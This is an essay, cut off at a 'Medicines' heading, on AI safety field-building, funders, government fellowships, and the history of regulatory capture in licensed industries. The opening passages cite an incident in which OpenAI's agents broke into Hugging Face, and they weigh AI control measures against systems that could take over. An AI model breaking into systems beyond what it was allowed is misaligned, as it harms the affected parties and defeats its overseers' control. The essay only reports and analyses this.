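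The author's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The author says that OpenAI's safety work had not kept pace with its models, and that the incident then gave AI companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. This example can show that a failure may prompt caution, but not that preventing the break-in would have left the world less safe, because nobody knows what OpenAI and its rivals would have done if it had not happened.

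The author concludes that the value of safety work depends on its timing. While AI systems are too weak to take over even without restraints, strict control measures may mainly suppress useful warnings. Once unrestrained systems could take over, the same measures become essential. The author therefore suggests that researchers should develop control methods now, but that companies should perhaps wait before using them. However, nobody knows when the first stage will end, and the author admits that it could be soon. Waiting too long would do far more harm than suppressing a warning. The small failures that serve as warnings also harm people who never agreed to take part.

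Christiano answered a version of this argument in 2023. He thought it unreasonably optimistic to expect superficial problems to force people into deep solutions, since people usually find another superficial fix. The 2026 argument's proponent also concedes that preventing warnings may be only slightly harmful, because small early failures can prompt work that prevents larger ones.

Some kinds of work largely escape both parts of the argument:

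- **Alignment research for much stronger systems** brings companies little profit now and removes few present warnings.
- **Methods for verifying an international treaty** do not replace anything that a company would pay for.
- **Policy advocacy** can turn a warning into a law, although companies may respond by spending more on lobbying.
- **Tests that reveal dangerous behaviour** can make a problem visible, unless the company quietly fixes it before anyone outside finds out.

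The author recommends donating to advocacy groups and knows people who do such work, so some caution about the third item is sensible. The general distinction is still useful for judging training programmes. If one graduate makes a company's current chatbot more polite and another works out how to verify a treaty, both count as successful placements, but the company would probably have paid someone else to do the first job.

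## How does the field's growth shape its ideas and its influence on government?

A graduate may improve a chatbot or work out how to verify a treaty, depending partly on what her teachers, mentors and funders consider important. In AI safety, these people often know one another and have read the same authors. A newcomer may hear the arguments in a student group, take a BlueDot course and spend a summer with a MATS mentor. She may then apply for a grant from Coefficient Giving, which funds many such programmes.

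### What the field reads, and who pays for it

The 2023 survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives some idea of what people in the field have read in common. Respondents named Eliezer Yudkowsky more often than any other writer. He founded an early AI safety organisation and wrote many of the essays that drew people into the field, and 37 of the 329 respondents put his writing among the four main influences on their careers. The next four writers were all philosophers: William MacAskill (17 mentions), Peter Singer (14), Nick Bostrom (12) and Toby Ord (12). At most 28 per cent of respondents named any of the five. More people credited student groups and careers advice, though these may have passed on the same authors' ideas.

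Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, call the field an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four places where it forms its views: web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their study as an ethnography, which means they observed the community's practices instead of testing a hypothesis with numbers. Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruiting and research reinforce each other. For example, a forum post might make a problem popular, a prize might reward work on it, and a careers adviser might then send newcomers to the winners.

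In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried was giving away wealth from FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, to causes that included AI safety. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she did her study to see what this money would do for an already close-knit community. FTX's Future Fund paid some computer science professors to take a term off teaching and do safety research. According to Ahmed, they treated the money as just another grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund closed, but the community kept growing.

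The study explains how ideas spread, but it doesn't show that AI safety is more insular than other fields, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) compares AI safety with AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions. The paper's co-authorship map shows two dense clusters, so the ethics researchers who criticise AI safety as insular also work mostly with one another.

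Insularity makes agreement less informative. Suppose *n* people estimate the risk from AI, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *ρ*. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

Equivalent number of independent people = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If people's judgments have a correlation of 0.1, 100 people provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones, and 200 people provide as much as fewer than ten. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation in AI safety. But if it is at least that high, another hundred recruits from the same courses would add almost no evidence that the field's main beliefs are right, though they would do a lot of useful work.

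Reading groups can make their members' views more alike without anyone intending it. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people may leave believing the conclusions even if they skimmed the readings or noticed that they were confused. People who find the arguments unconvincing are also less likely to come back, so a group can become more united even if nobody changes their mind.

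Funders and prominent companies affect what people work on as well as what they believe. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in this research "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes a slower process in which frontier developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, the frameworks determine which tests researchers build, and the tests affect which research can get funded and published.

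Shared training also has advantages. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to hire someone he already knows than a stranger he has to vet. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo thinks even the fastest conferences are too slow, because three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. People with a shared vocabulary can read each other's drafts the same day. Such quick feedback helps most when an experiment will soon show whether an idea works, and much less with questions such as when AI will surpass human researchers, where the whole group could be wrong for years without finding out.

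Routes into AI safety have widened since 2023. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that the field is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, many of which used to regard it with suspicion. Policy fellowships advertise well outside the field's old networks. One example is Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). But newcomers with different backgrounds may still take the same courses and depend on the same grants. A second large funder willing to back people whom Coefficient Giving turns down would probably encourage more disagreement than further advertising would.

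### From fellowships into government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known route from technical work into American government. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, explains how it works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023):

1. Fellows spend about ten weeks in part-time training, where they learn how policymaking works and how to write for officials.
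2. They talk to congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks until a fellow and a host agree on a match.
3. Horizon funds the fellow to work full-time for the host for one or two years. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates earned $70,000.

This arrangement is legal and fairly common. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists a similar cohort of 15 technologists, who advise congressional offices on subjects from AI to energy. Zwetsloot himself sees fellowships as a poor substitute for permanent staff with technical knowledge.

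Fellowships can have effects long after they end. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, says that every fellow who had finished when it was written stayed in policy or public service. Some of these jobs may be at think tanks, but Horizon still seems to start policy careers rather than just lend people to government.

Specialist bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute hire technical staff directly, some of them from MATS. In the United States, Paul Christiano, who developed RLHF at OpenAI, later became head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Staff at these bodies test models rather than draft laws, so their shared background matters mainly when they decide which dangers to test for. A team drawn entirely from AI safety might focus on deception and neglect more ordinary failures.

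### The dispute over Horizon fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the Senate's AI work with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

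Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort. It also paid for much of the research that fellows and their colleagues might consult. Politico counted more than $15 million in grants to RAND in 2023, and $97 million since 2019 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Zwetsloot used to work.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would draw legislators' attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. He saw the fellowship as a way for the AI industry to place staff in Congress.

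Zwetsloot replied that Horizon does not pursue policy goals, direct fellows to particular offices or select them for their beliefs about long-term risk. He told the Chronicle that Horizon refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. His examples of its work included a fellow who helped run the government's free COVID test and mask programme, which was unrelated to AI. Spokespeople for several offices said that senators or senior staff, not fellows, decided policy.

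These replies mostly answer the charge that Open Philanthropy was giving fellows instructions. Selection matters more, because a donor who wants more attention to catastrophic risk doesn't need to instruct a fellow who already cares about it. Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. The document suggests that the programme once looked for people with the funder's concerns, but not that it rejected everyone else.

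Horizon has grown since then, and its notice for the 2027 cohort mentions more than 100 other fellows and alumni. By late 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The conservative Heritage Foundation has also recruited some Horizon fellows.

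Horizon's funding has become harder to trace. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a charity and later recommends where it should go. The filings show the charity but not the donor, and they list the purpose of the $7.5 million only as "health". Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked in 2023 how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and these records don't show it.

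### Is it a form of capture?

Horizon's donors do not easily fit the definition of regulatory capture, because their stated aim is to restrain AI companies. A case reported two months after Politico's first article fits the definition more closely. In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, Bordelon (2023) described six AI fellows in Congress whose programme had substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The money went through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a long-established scientific society.

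| | Donor-funded: Horizon | Company-funded: the AAAS fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's interest | Mostly a belief about which risks matter, but some donors and advisers have had ties to AI companies | A direct financial stake in the rules |
| Disclosure | Publishes its fellows' names; some large grants hide the original donor | AAAS named its corporate backers |
| Accountability | The host office supervises the fellow but does not pay the salary | The same |

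Company funding creates the worse conflict of interest, but here it was also easier to see. Accountability is similar in the two programmes. A senator can dismiss a fellow and voters can remove the senator, but neither can control a donor who pays for the same kind of adviser in many offices.

The two kinds of funding also overlap through people. In 2023, Moskovitz had money in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, was a trustee of the body Anthropic had set up to oversee its mission, and at one point also advised Horizon. Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company, RAND said the same of Matheny, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit into philanthropy. These answers address personal gain but not friendship and loyalty, which can also affect judgement.

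Such ties might also lead donors not to fund some causes. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* relayed a claim by the activist Holly Elmore that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns to pause AI because they could lose influence inside AI companies. If she is right, the companies benefit without asking for anything. This second-hand claim about donors' motives is weak evidence, but it could be tested against a list of rejected grant applications.

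Actual policy gives the capture charge little support so far. Congress has not enacted Blumenthal's licensing plan. In May 2024 Schumer and the three senators with Horizon fellows published their plan for AI policy. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, notes that the plan made headlines for its focus on innovation, though it had a section on safeguarding against AI risks. If the fellows had taken over these offices, the plan would probably have been more cautious.

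Influence is more plausible on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. One Horizon fellow supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the agency that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks also had a fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the best chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it. The bill could have reduced Nvidia's sales, so it would be a poor example of capture by the chip industry. AI developers might have gained easier access to chips, but national security concerns could explain the bill even if the fellow had no part in it.

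Stretton's rule would keep donor-funded AI experts away from AI policy, and would also exclude the AAAS fellows. That could leave some offices more dependent on lobbyists. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* cites a count of 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from, which would be a better first step. The disclosure should include the people behind donor-advised funds and any large stake they hold in an AI company. Fellows could then stay out of decisions that would clearly affect such a stake.

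### Effective altruism and party politics

Politico's article was about government staff, but it introduced effective altruism as a movement that the "disgraced" founder of FTX had made famous. AI safety groups that never took FTX money can suffer from the same association, because so many people entered the field through effective altruism. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's link to the movement. Leaving it out may avoid an awkward conversation, but a journalist who discovers the link later can present it as a secret. The harm FTX did to the field's reputation is hard to measure, but it did not stop the field from growing or congressional offices from taking fellows.

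Being associated with one party could do more lasting damage, because control of government changes. Matheny told a RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed an executive action expected from the Biden White House the following week. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025.

The left and right also have different reasons to dislike the field's donors. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, presented Politico's findings as a story about "left-wing" money, while TYT (2023), a left-wing programme, presented them as a story about billionaires. Horizon's nine Republican and six Democratic placements are some evidence against the charge of partisanship, although they don't show what the fellows believe. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may need a broader base to get what it wants. A broader base would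 also make it harder to dismiss the field as the project of a few donors.

### Do reports and failed bills educate legislators?

Some advocates complain that governance research seldom reaches lawmakers, even when other researchers praise it. ABC News describes company lobbyists using slides and short briefing papers to get time with lawmakers and their staff. If the complaint is right, the number of policy papers is a poor measure of influence, and a graduate may have more influence by explaining one paper to a legislative aide than by writing three.

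Researchers can sometimes get policy proposals directly to legislative staff. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, said he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He also asked the recipients of one email to keep the document off the public internet. RAND explained that it was not yet final, but legislative staff were already seeing it while outside critics could not check its assumptions.

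80,000 Hours claims that SB-1047, a vetoed California bill, educated policymakers. This is plausible because legislators have to vote on a bill, so it gets more attention than a paper. California passed a narrower law on frontier AI the following year, which fits the claim, but AI had also become more capable and prominent by then. Opponents also learn from a failed bill, including which arguments persuade a governor to veto it. Interviews with legislators could help separate these effects, especially if researchers asked them what they believed before the bill and who changed their minds.

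## What is regulatory capture, and what happened in other licensed industries?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence causes a policy to go against the public interest. Wei, Ezell and colleagues adapt this definition from the social science literature in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They add that most people who write about AI use the term more narrowly, to mean established firms backing strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out.

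A bad policy is not enough to show regulatory capture, because legislators can write one through haste or ignorance, or because voters want it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many commentators treated the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, as a typical captured agency. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, summarise a study by Christopher Carrigan, who found that the industry pressured the agency, but so did voters and elected politicians, who had also given it aims that were hard to reconcile.

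Industry influence alone does not amount to capture either. Companies often know things that regulators don't, and a firm that talks an agency out of a technical mistake has influenced policy for the better.

An industry's gain from a decision doesn't prove capture either. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which limited the room for new stations. Later writers attributed this to quiet pressure from existing stations, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence of improper pressure in the historical record. Listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

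The hardest term in the definition is "the public interest". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, mention two ways to measure it, by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose or by the costs and benefits that economists calculate. They don't choose between the two, and ask only that anyone who alleges capture state what the public interest required, clearly enough that someone else could show the claim is wrong.

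### Why an industry might ask for regulation

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He saw rules that do burden an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions. The article became the founding text of capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it.

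Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitute products, and price-fixing. Money is the most obvious but often the least useful, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. His example was America's limit on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. A cash payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery, while they could keep the import quotas to themselves. He therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

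Trucking was one of his examples. Companies filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new interstate licences, and freight volume grew immensely. Yet the number of licensed carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959.

According to this theory, voters put up with such arrangements because each of them loses so little. In 1971, $5 billion a year came to about $25 for each American. Hardly anyone will study oil policy to save $25 a year, but a refiner with millions at stake will pay for lobbyists and can supply the votes and campaign money that politicians need.

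An industry can also use rules to hold back a competitor. In the early 1930s railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and every state limited truck weights. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler compared the states and found stricter limits where railway journeys were shorter, which is where trucks threatened the railways most. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors explained about half the variation in limits between states.

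The importance of roads suggests that legislators also cared about public highways, so the railways did not get everything they wanted. Regulation also sometimes favours smaller firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market.

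His method is the weakest part of the argument. He held that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects", so if truckers lose and railways gain, the law's purpose was to help railways. Carpenter and Moss object that this assumes what it should prove. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation moves income from somebody to somebody else, so anyone looking for winners will almost certainly find some. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary puts overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses.

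### When campaigners and profiteers back the same rule

In 1976 the academic economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed federal regulations. He expected to teach regulators basic economics, but many of them already knew quite a bit. He was more surprised that some companies seemed afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this using the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down competitors for a day. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists' moral argument gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for laws that also made money for the bootleggers.

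Yandle also argued that regulators want to avoid mistakes, enforcement problems and angry legislators. A simple uniform rule helps with all of these, even if it costs the public more than a flexible one. For example, regulators made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney. A target for the whole plant could have reduced pollution by the same amount at much lower cost. A wasteful rule may therefore come from an agency's caution rather than from industry influence.

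People who want AI regulation are sometimes compared to the Baptists who supported Sunday closing laws, and AI companies to the bootleggers who profited from them. But a bootlegger's support doesn't make a law bad. If Sunday closing reduced drunken violence enough, it served the public even if bootleggers profited. And if the Baptists had enough votes to pass the law on their own, the bootleggers didn't cause it. To show capture, a critic would have to find something the bootleggers changed, such as a clause that closed the bars but left illegal sellers alone.

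### How a fixed cost can shut out rivals

A company can accept a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It works best when the cost is fixed, meaning that a firm pays the same amount whatever its size. Suppose a licence requires $10 million a year of testing, legal work and record-keeping:

| Firm's annual revenue | Annual cost of the licence | Share of revenue |
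|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $10 million | 0.05% |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |
| $20 million | $10 million | 50% |

If the smallest firm would otherwise have made a profit of 10 per cent, or $2 million, the licence turns this into a loss of $8 million, so the firm will probably close or never open.

The largest firm also pays, so it gains only if the rule protects enough sales that rivals would otherwise have taken. If the firm earns 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs to protect $50 million of sales, or 0.25% of its revenue, to cover the $10 million it pays. If the rule protects 1% of its revenue, the firm gains $40 million in profit, for a net gain of $30 million.

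A cost that rises with size has no such effect. A charge of 0.05 per cent of revenue would cost the largest firm the same $10 million but the smallest only $10,000. Whether a rule protects established firms therefore depends heavily on how its costs are divided among firms.

Fixed costs are poor evidence of capture, because useful rules impose them too. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory. American law requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, and its costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Either rule might be worth having even if it reduces competition.

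Cotton mills are a disputed case of capture. Federal rules limited the dust that gives textile workers lung disease, and large mills stopped asking for changes once they had paid for the equipment to comply. The economist W. Kip Viscusi presumed that they now valued the rules as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rules could have lasted for other reasons, including public support and the difficulty of changing any American law. A letter from a mill owner asking officials to keep the rules to deter competitors would be stronger evidence of capture than the mills' silence.

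### Rules that end up too weak

Stigler focused mainly on industries that gain from regulation, but most companies that lobby today probably want less of it. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when firms get a rule weakened, or keep an agency from enforcing it, against the public interest. They judge this to be considerably more common now than the use of rules to block entry. One reason is that many newer laws on health, safety and the environment cover all industries at once, and businesses unite more easily behind lower costs for everybody than behind a barrier that helps some of them and hurts others.

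*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the theories of how this influence works. In one family of models, a legislature oversees a regulator, which oversees a firm that knows its own costs better than either of them does. Suppose an electricity company needs $80 million a year to supply a city but says it needs $100 million. A regulator who discovers the truth can report it, or stay silent and hope for a well-paid job at the company later. If the regulator stays silent, customers overpay by $20 million a year. Other models cover firms that threaten officials or influence them by choosing what information to share.

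An industry may influence officials without offering them jobs or threatening them. The legal scholar James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which officials spend so much time with an industry that they adopt its worldview. They may sincerely believe they are serving the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that this happens, but count it as capture only if firms set out to shape those beliefs for their own gain.

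They hold every charge of capture to the same standard. Someone who makes one should:

1. Say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could refute.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended this and took steps effective enough to have caused a good part of the change.

Most accusations fail on the third requirement, because companies rarely write down such plans. Dal Bó's review also found that "empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of regulatory capture is scarce". Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls their definition exceptionally demanding. The definition will certainly miss some real cases, since the firms that hide their influence best will appear not to have any. But a looser standard would count the Radio Commission of 1927 as captured.

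Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter express this in a short equation:

Net benefit of a rule = *B* − *K* − *C*

Suppose a safety rule has benefits (*B*) of $100 million and ordinary costs (*K*) of $60 million. If capture does $25 million of harm (*C*), the public is still $15 million better off than with no rule, and the capture is weak. If capture does $45 million of harm, the public is $5 million worse off, and the capture is strong. Only strong capture justifies abolishing the rule, and even then a replacement may be better than no rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

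### What happened in five industries

Licensing has a long record outside AI, and it supports neither Stigler's rule nor the hope that a well-meant licence will work as planned.

| Industry | What went wrong, if anything | Was it capture? |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines, 1938–78 | The regulator kept out new competitors | Probably, though proof of the airlines' part is incomplete |
| Occupations | Licences raise pay and prices, often without better service | Clearly in some trades, not in all |
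| Nuclear power | Lax oversight before 1975, and complaints of excessive caution since | Disputed for the early period, unlikely for the later one |
| Aircraft certification | Lax oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX | Partly, but Boeing also deceived the regulator |
| Medicines | High costs that favour large firms | Little sign of it in the basic rule, which protected the public |

### Airlines

From 1938, an airline needed a federal certificate to carry passengers on scheduled flights between states. The sixteen main existing airlines received theirs almost automatically. Others had to persuade the regulator, later called the Civil Aeronautics Board, that the public needed another carrier. By 1971, Stigler noted, the Board had not allowed any new long-distance airline. It did admit some small local carriers after the Second World War, but for years kept them mostly off the main routes.

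A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy investigated the Board in 1975 and found that 79 companies had applied to enter scheduled domestic service between 1950 and 1974, and that the Board had approved none. Sometimes the Board delayed an application instead of refusing it outright. World Airways applied in 1967 to offer low-fare flights between New York and Los Angeles. The Board took no action for more than six years, then dismissed the application because its evidence was out of date.

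Passengers paid higher fares as a result. The Board had no power over airlines that flew only within one state, and in the mid-1970s a flight between Los Angeles and San Francisco cost about half as much as a regulated flight of similar length in the eastern United States. Congress passed a law in 1978 that phased out controls on routes and fares, and the Board closed at the end of 1984.

The airlines were protected from new competitors but could not compete with each other on price, so they competed with better meals and more frequent flights. Their planes often flew half empty, and much of what passengers overpaid went toward the cost of empty seats, so the airlines did not get rich.

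Carpenter and Moss think this case comes closer than any other in American history to meeting their standard, but that proof of the airlines' role "remains elusive". Some evidence does point to them. Their trade association lobbied for the 1938 law, and most of them fought its repeal. But the Board's members may also have believed, as many people did in the 1930s, that too much competition would ruin the airlines and make flying less safe. That belief could account for the early refusals, but it is a much less convincing explanation for 79 failed applications over 24 years, when cheaper airlines were flying safely in California.

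### Occupational licences

Occupational licensing makes it a crime to do a job without permission. Stigler tested whether politically stronger occupations got licensing laws sooner. He studied eleven occupations, from barbers to lawyers, and expected the larger and more urban ones to get laws first. All nine of his statistically significant results were in the direction he expected, but more than half of his results were not significant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". The evidence on vets fits the theory well, because livestock farmers are an organised group of customers and states with a lot of livestock licensed vets later.

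*Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) found that licensed American workers earned about 18 per cent more than similar unlicensed ones, though some of this gap may reflect differences in ability that the survey didn't measure. The White House report *Occupational Licensing* (2015) reviewed earlier research and found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in nine of eleven studies, but with better quality in only two of twelve.

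Research on nurse practitioners, who do some of the work of doctors, gives a more precise estimate. Some American states let them treat patients independently, and others require a doctor's supervision. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found that the stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16 per cent. It found no improvement in infant mortality.

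Licences can also save lives when customers cannot tell whether a worker is competent. American states began to require licences for midwives in the early twentieth century. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared states before and after licensing and estimated that the laws cut deaths of mothers by roughly 7 per cent. Many midwives then had no formal training, so even a basic requirement could make a difference. Louisiana also licenses florists, though an untrained florist seems unlikely to pose a similar danger.

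The best proof of capture in these records comes from teeth whitening. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists. When beauty salons began to whiten teeth for less money, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the salons and their suppliers to stop. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that such a board can face competition law unless the state actively supervises it. The intent, action and effect are all documented, which is rare and was possible partly because the regulators were themselves the competitors.

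### Nuclear power

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build nuclear reactors and told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the new industry and to license it safely. These two jobs soon came into conflict. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The Commission's safety advisers reported that nobody knew enough to be sure it could run there without danger to the public. The Commission initially kept the report from the public and granted the construction permit anyway. Ten years later part of the reactor's fuel melted, though little radiation escaped.

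Emergency cooling was a broader problem. If a reactor loses its cooling water, a backup system must flood the core before the fuel melts. Small-scale tests around 1970 suggested that the backup water might not reach the core. Public hearings in 1972 and 1973 revealed that several of the Commission's own experts had doubted the safety rules their managers were defending. In 1974 Congress split the Commission. The next year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a different agency took over research and promotion.

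This was lax oversight, but only partly capture. Companies wanted permits and benefited when the Commission played down its doubts. But the government also wanted nuclear power, for prestige and electricity, and had written that aim into the law. A commissioner could approve a doubtful reactor without any company asking him to. A conflict of interest inside an agency can therefore do the same harm as capture, even without pressure from industry.

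Later critics made the opposite complaint, that the regulator was too demanding. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the new regulator required many expensive changes, some to plants already under construction. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing the information for its design certification application. Georgia's two newest reactors received their licences in 2012 but began commercial operation only in 2023 and 2024. The regulator does not deserve all the blame, however. Construction problems caused most of the delay in Georgia, and high interest rates and weak demand for electricity had ended many earlier projects in the 1970s and 1980s.

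Excessive caution harms the regulated industry, so it doesn't fit the usual definition of capture. Carpenter and Moss allow that other groups, such as activists, can capture a regulator too, and sellers of coal and gas gain when reactors are late. But showing capture would require evidence that these groups caused the delays. Yandle's simpler explanation is that a nuclear regulator gets far more blame for an accident than for a power station that was never built. Splitting the old Commission removed a reason to approve unsafe reactors, but it did nothing to correct this imbalance and may have made it worse.

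### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new type of airliner, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part itself. It has long authorised some employees of aircraft makers to do checks on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing chose which of its employees would do these checks and managed their work. By late 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

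The MAX had new software that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made it about four times as powerful, but a safety assessment that went to the FAA still used the old figure. Boeing also got the FAA's agreement to leave the software out of pilots' manuals. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated the software on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

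The House transportation committee's final report in 2020 found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging, including on the protection of the aircraft's rudder cables. Boeing and its trade association had also lobbied for a law that widened manufacturers' role in certification, which Congress passed weeks before the first crash. These facts provide much of the evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for: an undisputed public interest, a shift towards what the company wanted, and deliberate action by the company.

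The charge of capture is weaker, though, for the software itself. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how the software worked, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Officials who were deceived could have failed the public without favouring Boeing. Delegation made the deception easier because fewer people outside Boeing were in a position to notice it.

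Delegation can also be a reasonable choice. Moss and Carpenter describe a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, in which the regulator of a very complex industry must rely on the companies for information. Its decisions look favourable to industry, but the public may be better off than if the regulator banned the activity or left it unregulated. American airlines had not had a major fatal crash since 2009, under much the same system of delegation. By the equation above, that record suggests weak capture at most, though two crashes in five months still justified the regulator taking back some of the work it had delegated.

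### Medicines

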